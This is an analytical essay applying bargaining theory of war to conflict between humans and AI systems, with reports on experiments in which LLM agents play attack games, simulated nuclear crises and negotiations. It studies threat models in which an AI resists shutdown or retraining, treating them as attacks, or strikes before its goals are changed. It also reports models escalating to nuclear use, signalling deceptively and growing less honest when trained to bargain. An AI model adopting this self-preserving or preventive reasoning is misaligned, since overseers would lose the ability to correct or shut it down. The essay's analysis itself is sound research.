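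Humans and AIs may also have to bargain over power. An AI can pursue almost any goal better if it becomes more capable and nobody can turn it off. Humans have the opposite interest, so an off-switch and the AI's right to improve itself are likely to be among the main things in dispute. Any agreement about them would affect who would win a later war.

Suppose an AI would win a war against humans with probability 0.6 without an off-switch and 0.1 with one, and each side would lose 0.1 of the value of the stake by fighting. Without the switch, the AI can expect 0.5 from fighting. Humans offer it 0.55 of the stake if it accepts the switch. This is better than war for both sides, but once humans have the switch, the AI can expect nothing from fighting, so humans can take back everything they gave it. An AI that foresees this will refuse unless something else binds humans to their offer.

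Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement either, since even a small improvement would give an AI system a little more power. As with strategic territory, such gains need not cause a war if power shifts smoothly. Humans could allow improvements in small steps, but an off-switch that controls every copy of a system is harder to divide. A switch that worked on only some copies would shift less power.

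### Wars without shared limits

The third cause in Goldstein's paper is a lack of focal points. A focal point is an option that stands out so clearly that each side expects the other to choose it. The economist Thomas Schelling found that people trying to name the same positive number without talking tend to choose 1. He thought that countries limit their wars in a similar way, by stopping at a coastline or not using gas or nuclear weapons.

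Goldstein represents the choice between limited and total war as a Stag Hunt. Each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one side limits itself, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore does better by limiting itself only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

Many of the limits on how humans fight wars depend on the two sides being alike. Each army spares the other's civilians partly because it has civilians of its own to protect. AIs may have no civilians, cities or territory that humans could spare in return. Their data centers may be in human cities, in which case humans could not attack them without killing many people. Even retaliating in kind requires both sides to recognize what counts as the same kind of act.

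This is a better explanation of why a war might escalate than of why it would start. If both sides expect any war to become total, they expect to lose more by fighting, which widens the bargaining range before a war begins. Goldstein calls the lack of focal points a commitment problem, but in his table neither side would gain by breaking an agreement to fight a limited war if it expected the other side to comply. Humans and AIs could therefore settle on limits by talking, provided each believed what the other said.

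### Goldstein's proposals

| Cause | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|
| Disagreement about who would win | Better tests of military abilities, research into how AI systems work internally, wargames, and AIs that analyze information as humans do |
| Shifts in power | Limits on how fast AI abilities grow, and on AIs' ability to improve other AIs |
| Missing focal points | Separate civilian and military AIs, AIs with physical bodies, and a territory for AIs, such as Antarctica |

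Goldstein also revives a 1955 idea of the physicist Leo Szilard, in which each side publishes a "price list" for attacks. For example, humans might announce which computing cluster they would destroy in return for each city the AIs destroyed. Other proposals would make it harder for AIs to act together, by building them in many different ways or giving them a strong attachment to existing countries. Trade would make peace more valuable. Humans could also make AIs citizens of existing democracies or help them found a democratic state, since democracies seem almost never to fight one another.

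Some of these proposals conflict, since an AI state would give AIs the government that others try to keep them from forming. If AIs cannot act together, no one can sign a treaty on their behalf, and a human government might have to make peace with each system separately. A limit on AI growth is also a bargain over power, unless humans impose it while they are still clearly stronger. Better measurement has fewer drawbacks, though a test that convinced humans they were about to fall behind could give them a reason to attack.

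### A settlement that leaves humans very little

Even if a settlement exists, it may leave humans with very little. Suppose the AI side would win a war with probability 0.95, and fighting would reduce its payoff by 0.02 of the stake and humans' payoff by 0.05. The AI side can expect 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93 from war, so it will leave humans at most 7 percent of the stake. Humans can expect 0.05 − 0.05 = 0, so they would prefer any positive share to war. If the two sides split the gains from peace equally, humans keep 3.5 percent. If the AI side makes a single demand that humans must accept or reject, humans keep almost nothing.

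Whether 7 percent is a disaster depends on what the two sides are dividing. Seven percent of the resources of many star systems would be far more than humanity has now, but 7 percent of the Earth's land would not be enough for present-day farming. An AI trying to expand quickly might also want the Earth's land and energy most at the start, when humans would have nowhere else to go.

The most that humans can keep depends on the AI side's chance of winning and its costs from war. Extra destruction that falls only on humans does not raise this maximum. If humans could raise the AI side's cost from 0.02 to 0.2, the maximum would rise from 7 to 25 percent. In Goldstein's version of the model, the same total destruction would let humans keep up to 1 − 0.95 × 0.93, or about 12 percent, because the winner bears the damage and the AI side is almost sure to win.

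These terms may not last. If the AI side's chance of winning later rises to 0.99 and its costs stay the same, it can demand that humans give up everything above 3 percent. Barnett's argument gives a reason to expect a bargain, but little basis for estimating how much humans would have left.

### Legal rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose making peace more valuable to both humans and AGIs by giving AGIs the legal right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Corporations already have such rights, and the argument does not depend on whether AIs are conscious. Barnett (2024), in a forum post about an early version of the paper, wrote that it matched many of his own thoughts.

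Under present law, AI systems are property. A company that owns a partly misaligned AGI has a strong incentive to shut it down or retrain it, and the AGI has a strong incentive to resist. Salib and Goldstein count both shutdown and retraining as human attacks, and give these payoffs:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

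This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both sides attack. A law against deleting AIs might not be enough to change this. To make obedience better than rebellion, the law must leave an exploited AI with more than 1,000. But humans will exploit AIs only if humans keep more than 3,000. Both conditions can hold if there is 5,000 to share, but not if a war's greater costs reduce the prize to 3,999. Humans would also gain by repealing the law later, and the AIs would know this.

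A contract not to attack would be no better, because the winner of a war could destroy the courts. But courts could enforce small bargains, such as trading computing time for a vaccine. In the model, each trade gives each side a payoff of 3, and they can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained from a successful attack.

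Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally only increase the number of trades needed to make peace the better option. But if each side values every trade 0.1 percent less than the one before, an endless series of trades is worth only 3,000, so peace would never be worth more than a successful attack. The argument holds only if trade is frequent enough, or grows fast enough, to outweigh the parties' impatience.

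Trade also turns the game into a Stag Hunt, in which mutual attack is still an equilibrium. If peaceful trade is worth 5,001 to each side, a side does best to trade only if it is at least 99.9 percent sure the other will not attack, but if trade is worth 10,000, it needs to be only about 17 percent sure. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to become very large, and think granting AI systems rights would itself signal that humans intended to cooperate.

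In Fearon's terms, lost trade is a cost of war. If the AI side in the unequal example would also lose trade worth 0.1 by fighting, its total cost would rise from 0.02 to 0.12, and humans could keep up to 17 percent instead of 7. Trade has this effect only if humans have something to sell that the AI side could not take by force.

Salib and Goldstein think humans might have something to sell even after AIs surpass them at every task. They compare this to a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300, because she can earn $500 in that half hour. Likewise, an AI short of chips might pay humans to maintain its servers. But an AI short of energy, which humans also need, might do better to let them starve. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would fail against an AI that could defeat humanity with almost no losses and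 had no use for trade.

### Whether rights would make AIs more dangerous

AIs could use their earnings to buy weapons or improve themselves, then attack once they no longer needed humans. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. These duties would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight or to buy political influence, and would require them to disclose information to regulators. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped an AI gain power, even if the violation had not yet harmed anyone. Salib and Goldstein also advise against giving AIs broad rights to privacy, because humans who could not estimate an AI's strength would find it harder to reach a compromise.

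They argue that rights can only make conflict with moderately powerful AIs less likely, because conflict is practically certain without them. This conclusion depends on their choice of payoffs. They acknowledge that the situation could also be modeled as a Stag Hunt or a game of Chicken, and in either game the two sides might have stayed at peace without new rights. In that case, rights that made an AI much stronger could turn a manageable risk into a war that humans would lose.

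Salib and Goldstein also suggest ways to ensure that an AI would still lose a lot by attacking humans. One is a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if humans were about to lose a war. This might deter an AI that valued chips much more than humans did. But threats of this kind were a concern in the 2020 agenda, and an accident or a misread warning could set the system off.

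### One humanity and one AI

Salib and Goldstein's model has only two players, "humans" and "AIs". They point out that scholars routinely treat whole countries as single players. They add that many copies of one AGI might count as a single decision-maker if they shared goals and could coordinate. They also suggest that the first AGI might discourage investment in others.

Treating humans as a single player is harder to justify, partly because, as Salib and Goldstein themselves say, a company that shuts down an AGI gets most of the benefit while everyone bears the risk of retaliation. A company might therefore start a conflict that humanity as a whole would have avoided. AI rights reduce this danger only if the law can restrain every company and government able to attack.

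The payoffs also depend on which humans the AI faces. An AGI that still relies on its developer's data centers and engineers would gain much less by destroying the developer. If a successful attack were worth less to it than the 3,000 it gets from peace, attacking would no longer be its dominant strategy. The protection this dependence gives the developer would weaken as the AGI found other places to run.

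With more players, some humans and some AIs might fight on the same side. A government could use its own AIs against a rogue system, or an AI could offer one country help against another in exchange for protection. Barnett thought a war involving AIs was possible but doubted that the sides would divide neatly into humans and AIs.

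## Whether AI agents behave like unitary rational states

Fearon says in a footnote that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate but cumbersome name for his subject. His model treats each state as a single actor that bears the losses from its own wars and chooses whatever serves it best. AI systems may not fit this description. The company that runs a system may profit from a conflict that harms other people, the system may have preferences that make conflict attractive, or it may bargain badly.

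### Leaders who gain while others pay

In 1795 Immanuel Kant complained that a ruler could decide on war lightly, because he would not lose his banquets, hunting or country houses. Jackson and Morelli include this problem in a bargaining model in *Political Bias and War*. They define a leader's political bias as the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of the losses. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs gains and losses as the whole country would.

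Suppose two countries each have wealth of 100 and even odds of winning a war. The war would cost each of them 10, and the winner would take 40 from the loser. Each country can then expect gains of 20 and losses of 30, so war is worth −10 to it. A leader with a bias of 2 counts the gains double, as 40, and wants to fight. Suppose only one country has a biased leader, who takes the same share of any payment for keeping the peace as of the gains from war:

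| Leader's bias | Smallest payment that keeps the peace | Most the other country would pay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None needed | 10 | Peace |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | Peace, for a payment between 5 and 10 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 10 | War |

In the last row, both sides know the odds and the costs and could sign a binding treaty, but they fight because no payment satisfies both one country's leader and the other country's people. Jackson and Morelli call this an agency problem, meaning that the person who bargains has different incentives from the people represented.

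Davis argues in *War as a Redistributive Problem* that an agency problem isn't enough to cause a war. If the country as a whole loses by fighting, those who would suffer could pay the leader not to fight. Suppose a war has expected gains of 20 and expected losses of 30, and a leader with a bias of 4 would receive 40 percent of the gains and bear 10 percent of the losses. The leader can expect 8 − 3 = 5 from war, and everyone else can expect 12 − 27 = −15. The others could pay the leader 5 and still be better off by 10. They would fail to buy peace only if more than two-thirds of their payment were lost before it reached the leader. Davis calls such losses redistributive frictions, and they include the cost of collecting taxes and the embarrassment of openly paying off an arms manufacturer.

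These frictions could be large when a company profits from an aggressive AI system. The people the system harms may be scattered across many countries and may not know which company is responsible, so they would find it very hard to jointly pay the company to stop. Liability law could give the company some of the same incentive to stop by making it bear the losses.

### Choosing an aggressive agent

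Companies and users that delegate bargaining to AI agents create another agency problem, because an agent accounts for the costs of a failed deal only if its goals or instructions include them. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had language models bargain over supply contracts. They varied how much a delay really costs the company separately from how patient the company's prompt tells its agent to be, though economists usually treat the two as one. A company can prompt its agent to have any level of patience, even though it can't easily change what a delay really costs it. The patience written into the prompts accounted for 90 percent of the explained variation in how agents split the gains.

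A company might therefore choose an agent that is tougher than itself. Jackson and Morelli find that countries have the same incentive. In the example, a country with an unbiased leader receives nothing from its neighbor, while a country whose leader has a bias of 2 receives between 5 and 10. But if both countries choose such leaders, both leaders want war, and each country can expect to lose 10. The choice of leader is therefore a game of Chicken. When payments are possible, at least one country appoints a biased leader in equilibrium, and war can follow if the countries are uncertain about each other's wealth and power when they choose.

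AI makes it easier to delegate bargaining to a stubborn agent. A country has to find a belligerent leader and then live with that person's other decisions, whereas a company can make its agent stubborn by adding a sentence to the prompt, which it can delete the next day. Because the prompt is so easy to change, the threat is also weaker, since a rival has no reason to give way to the agent if it expects the company to step in before the deal collapses.

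### Copies and changing goals

Copies of a model can act as opponents even though they have the same weights. Kenneth Payne's simulated nuclear crises in *AI Arms and Influence* included one game for each model against a copy of itself, and in each game the copies fought for the countries the experimenter had assigned them. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reached the nuclear stage by the fourth turn, and one had defeated the other by the seventh. Two copies of Gemini 3 Flash reached the nuclear stage on the first turn. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear threats and posturing.

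Whether copies of a model count as one actor depends less on their shared weights than on whose goals each copy serves and whether one copy will keep a promise that another has made. Two companies that use the same model are therefore still two actors. A thousand copies that work for one company under the same instructions are closer to one.

Fearon's states also keep the same aims throughout. An AI system's aims can change when its developer retrains it, when a user rewrites its instructions, or when it modifies itself. A rival that makes an agreement with the present version must consider whether the next version will honor it. A new human government normally inherits its predecessor's treaties, but AI systems have no such convention. A system could in principle bind itself by building a successor designed to carry out the agreement.

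Expected changes in goals could also create a version of the preventive war problem. A system that expects its developer to replace its goals next month is like a declining state, because even if it keeps all its abilities, a future version will use them for something else. Acting now may therefore look better to it than waiting, even if the developer would offer a compromise. The developer would have to make a credible promise to the system, but once its goals were replaced, the system would no longer have any reason to hold the developer to that promise.

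### Preferences that make conflict less costly

The bargaining range exists because both sides lose by fighting. Clifton describes conflict-prone preferences, including spite, unforgivingness and a taste for risk, that shrink the set of settlements an agent prefers to conflict. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept any settlement but its favorite. Two unforgiving agents with different favorites behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, though neither chose to commit. Like the two gamblers in the $100 game, agents with a taste for risk may prefer war to any division, although they would usually prefer a lottery to war.

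One can work out what spite does to Fearon's model. Suppose A subtracts s times B's payoff from its own, so that s measures how spiteful it is. A settlement that gives A the share x is worth x − s(1 − x) to A, and war is worth (p − cA) − s(1 − p − cB). A prefers the settlement if

x > p − (cA − s·cB)/(1 + s)

If B isn't spiteful, it still accepts any x below p + cB. The bargaining range then has width (cA + cB)/(1 + s), so spite on one side narrows the range but never closes it.

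In the $100 game, where war is worth $30 to each player, the range normally runs from $30 to $70. If the first player dislikes each dollar the other gets as much as it values a dollar of its own (s = 1), it demands at least $50, and the range shrinks to between $50 and $70. If both players are this spiteful, each demands at least $50, so the only split that meets both demands is an equal one, which is no better than war for either of them.

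Clifton suspects that training could select for spite if developers keep the agents that do best relative to their opponents. An agent that gives up 1 point to make its opponent lose 3 ends up 2 points further ahead of that opponent. If developers keep the higher scorer of the two, they select for exactly the preference with s = 1. The pressure is weaker in larger groups. If developers compare each agent with the average of ten others, making one of them lose 3 points lowers that average by only 0.3, so the attacker falls 0.7 points relative to the average.

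Hammond and colleagues add that agents trained to compete for a limited resource could develop similar dispositions. Some dispositions may appear only after an agent gains the ability to act on them, so a model that seems honest may just be bad at deceiving. Unlike evolutionary biologists, researchers can rerun a training process to see which traits it favors.

AI systems might also learn aggression from people. Clifton points out that people in disputes often act more aggressively than they would endorse on reflection. A system that infers human preferences from this behavior could mistake the excess aggression for a real preference.

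### Conflict that is costly only to humans

Clifton distinguishes conflict that is costly to the AI systems from conflict that is costly to humans. Only the systems' own costs determine whether they would rather settle. Suppose two AI systems dispute a stake worth 1, and a fight would cost each system 0.01 and humans 0.5. The bargaining range is only 0.02 wide. If each system overestimated its chance of winning by two percentage points, no settlement would satisfy both, and they would fight.

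A modest concern for people would widen the bargaining range considerably. If each system gave human losses a tenth of the weight it gave its own, each would count a fight as a loss of 0.06, and the range would be 0.12 wide. Humans here are in the same position as the citizens in Kant's complaint, except that they may have no way to pay or remove the decision-makers.

### An attack game without bargaining

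Political scientists such as Kai Quek have tested Fearon's two main causes of war on people in the laboratory. A test on AI agents would have to add one cause at a time and keep the rest of the game the same. For example, it could compare games in which both sides know each other's strength with games in which they don't, or games with and without a coming shift in power.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses a simpler game. In each period, every agent chooses whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ends the game. The prompt ranks the results as in the Prisoner's Dilemma: attacking a peaceful opponent is best, followed by peace, then mutual attack, then being attacked while doing nothing. Games last at most ten periods, but the agents normally don't know this.

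Chupilkin ran 320 games, 20 for each combination of four models and four versions of the game. The same model played every side. The table shows how often the games ended in war:

| Model | Two agents | Three agents | Two agents who know there are ten periods | Two agents who can send messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
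| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All models | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

Chupilkin concludes that language models respond to these changes much as international relations theories predict. The effects are fairly consistent in direction, but some are less informative than they look.

Adding a third agent makes war more likely even if no agent becomes more aggressive, because a single attack ends the peace. If every agent had attacked as readily as in the two-agent game, the war rate would still have risen to about 71 percent. Most of the remaining increase comes from Sonnet, the only model that was always peaceful with one opponent but sometimes attacked when it had two.

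The effect of a known ending depends on whether payoffs add up from one period to the next, which the prompt doesn't specify. Chupilkin gave the agents a ranking of results instead of numbers, to avoid an arbitrary scale. If only the final result counts, an agent that reasons backward from the tenth period should attack at once. Suppose instead that the four results are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 in each period, and that the agents add these up. Attacking a peaceful opponent in the first period earns 4 and ends the game, while nine periods of peace followed by mutual attack earn 29. Both agents should still attack in the tenth period, so a war rate of 100 percent is no surprise, but they have little reason to start early. Yet 60 of the 80 wars began in the first period. In its written reasoning, Gemini worked backward from the end and concluded that immediate attack was the only rational strategy.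 This is the textbook result for the ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but there the game continues after a player defects, whereas here an attack ends it.

The war rate also fell when agents could send messages, but almost all of the drop came before any agent had received one. Agents could read each other's messages only from the next period on, and 33 of the 34 wars in this version began in the first period. Chupilkin attributes the drop to signaling and trust, and in later periods agents did propose rules, such as announcing an attack one period in advance. But the initial restraint must have come from the prospect of talking, or from a prompt that made the situation sound more cooperative.

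The game is closer to the commitment problem of the two gunslingers than to Fearon's other causes of war, since each agent would like peace but gains by shooting first. It doesn't isolate that cause, because no version lets the agents make a binding commitment. The agents also have nothing to divide and can't propose a settlement. Chupilkin lists private information and shifting power as subjects for later experiments.

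### Simulated nuclear crises

In Payne's experiment, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew about it.

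The models' actions matched their announcements about 70 percent of the time. Claude and GPT-5.2 were consistent on 72 to 75 percent of turns, and Gemini on only half. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation, but 70 percent of its middle-level actions and 60 percent of its high-level ones were more aggressive than it had announced. Opponents could see this record but did not adjust to it.

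Fearon would expect rational opponents to ignore announcements that have no consequences for the speaker. These announcements had some, since a false one could damage a model's reputation, but reputations earned in one situation proved misleading in another. GPT-5.2 won none of its four open-ended games against other models, often because opponents had learned that it would hold back. When the scenario set a deadline, it won six of eight, and its typical peak escalation rose from nuclear posturing to threats of strategic nuclear attack. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

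No model ever chose any of the eight options from a minor concession to complete surrender, even when it was clearly losing. The mildest action any model chose was to return to the starting position, on 6.9 percent of turns. Opponents reduced their level of escalation after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats or strikes.

This is weaker evidence than it looks against the idea that AI agents would find Fearon's settlements. Every game ended with a winner and a loser, and Payne acknowledges that the code never specified what the leaders should try to maximize. If a model cared only about winning, a small concession and a ruined country might have been equally bad to it. Then there would have been no settlement that both sides preferred to fighting, and no puzzle about why they fought. We can't tell whether an outcome is inefficient without knowing how much each side minds the damage.

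The experiment also mixes Fearon's causes of war. Some scenarios involved a shift in power and others a fear of being struck first, while the accidents gave each side private information. No scenario had a matching version without the cause, and 21 games would be too few to separate several causes statistically. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but in two of those cases GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme and the accident rule escalated it to all-out war.

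### One model in different roles

The models' behavior nearly reversed between the two experiments. Sonnet was the most peaceful model in Chupilkin's game, and GPT-5 was the most warlike. In Payne's open-ended crises, Claude Sonnet 4 won every game against other models by escalating steadily, while GPT-5.2 was so restrained that opponents exploited it. The experiments used different versions of GPT and different prompts, so the results are weak evidence that either model is peaceful or warlike in general.

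Some of the apparent personalities came from the roles. Payne told the models that one of the two leaders was unpredictable, and both Gemini and Claude described their unpredictability as useful when playing that leader. The role does not explain everything, since GPT-5.2 never used unpredictability as a strategy. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from training that rewards answers people judge harmless. In Fearon's terms, such training could act like a high cost of war, which makes an agent less likely to start a fight but also lets a rival demand more.

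Describing a decision as a game can change what a model will do. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several of nine models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. Such an experiment may therefore show how a model plays a ruthless leader, and the model might act differently if it believed the weapons were real. Earlier work that Payne cites found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis, and highly sensitive to how the experimenters framed it.

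Models may still have stable preferences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) examined how models choose to spend their time and found strong, consistent preferences, many of which their developers do not seem to have trained on purpose. For example, models preferred abstract reflection to troubleshooting, although many had been heavily trained in coding. This supports treating a model as an actor with goals of its own, but stable preferences between tasks do not show that a model has a stable view of how much territory is worth a war.

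### Bargaining between AI agents

Bargaining experiments match Fearon's model more closely than games in which agents can only attack or wait, because the agents can agree on a price. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, also varied private information and kept the rest of the game the same. A buyer and a seller had six rounds to agree on the price of a product such as rice or soap, and both got nothing if they failed. In some trials each agent knew the other's limit, in others only one did, and in others neither did. Five models each played 320 trials, 80 for each arrangement.

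For every model, at least 97.5 percent of trials ended in a deal, regardless of what the agents knew. Informed agents usually misled their opponents but gained nothing by it. When a seller based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 knew the buyer's limit but the buyer did not know the seller's, the buyer took 70 percent of the gains, the opposite of what theory predicts. The uninformed side tended to open with an ambitious offer, and the informed side moved toward it.

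Private information did not cause failures here, but the game made failure easy to avoid. For rice, the seller's minimum was always between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's maximum was between $2.10 and $3.00, so every possible pair could accept a price of $2.10. This resembles Fearon's case in which states are uncertain only about each other's costs of war, and an arbitrator could always propose a settlement both would accept. Extra rounds also carried no penalty, so an agent could start with a greedy offer and then retreat. The experiment did not test the harder case, in which one side's hidden strength affects what the other can expect from a fight.

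Theory predicts that bargaining fails more often when agents can't be sure a deal is worth making. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, in general, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can guarantee every worthwhile trade between a buyer and a seller with private valuations. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) found that even the strongest agents it tested left some gains from trade unrealized.

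Liang and Xu had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba conduct 9,840 negotiations in which delay reduced the gains from a deal and only the buyer knew the level of demand for the product. The agents reached agreement 98.9 percent of the time, but took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for ideally rational bargainers. The delay destroyed between 21 and 34 percent of the possible gains. Private information cannot explain most of the delay, because the ideal bargainers had the same private information and settled much sooner.

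Fearon also makes the more basic assumption that no state accepts a settlement worse than war, but the least capable models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations. The rate was 0.6 percent for middle-tier models and zero for the most capable, so on this measure Fearon's assumption fits better as models improve. The most capable models took more rounds than the weakest, though they also found better contracts.

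Training agents to bargain better for themselves can leave both sides with worse results. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train agents to maximize their own profit, with no reward for spite or for beating the opponent. The trained agents got better deals but became less honest. When the researchers trained the buyer and the seller together, both became more aggressive, and their combined gains fell below those of untrained agents. In this game the two sides lose value only when they fail to agree, so the trained agents must have missed deals that untrained agents would have made.
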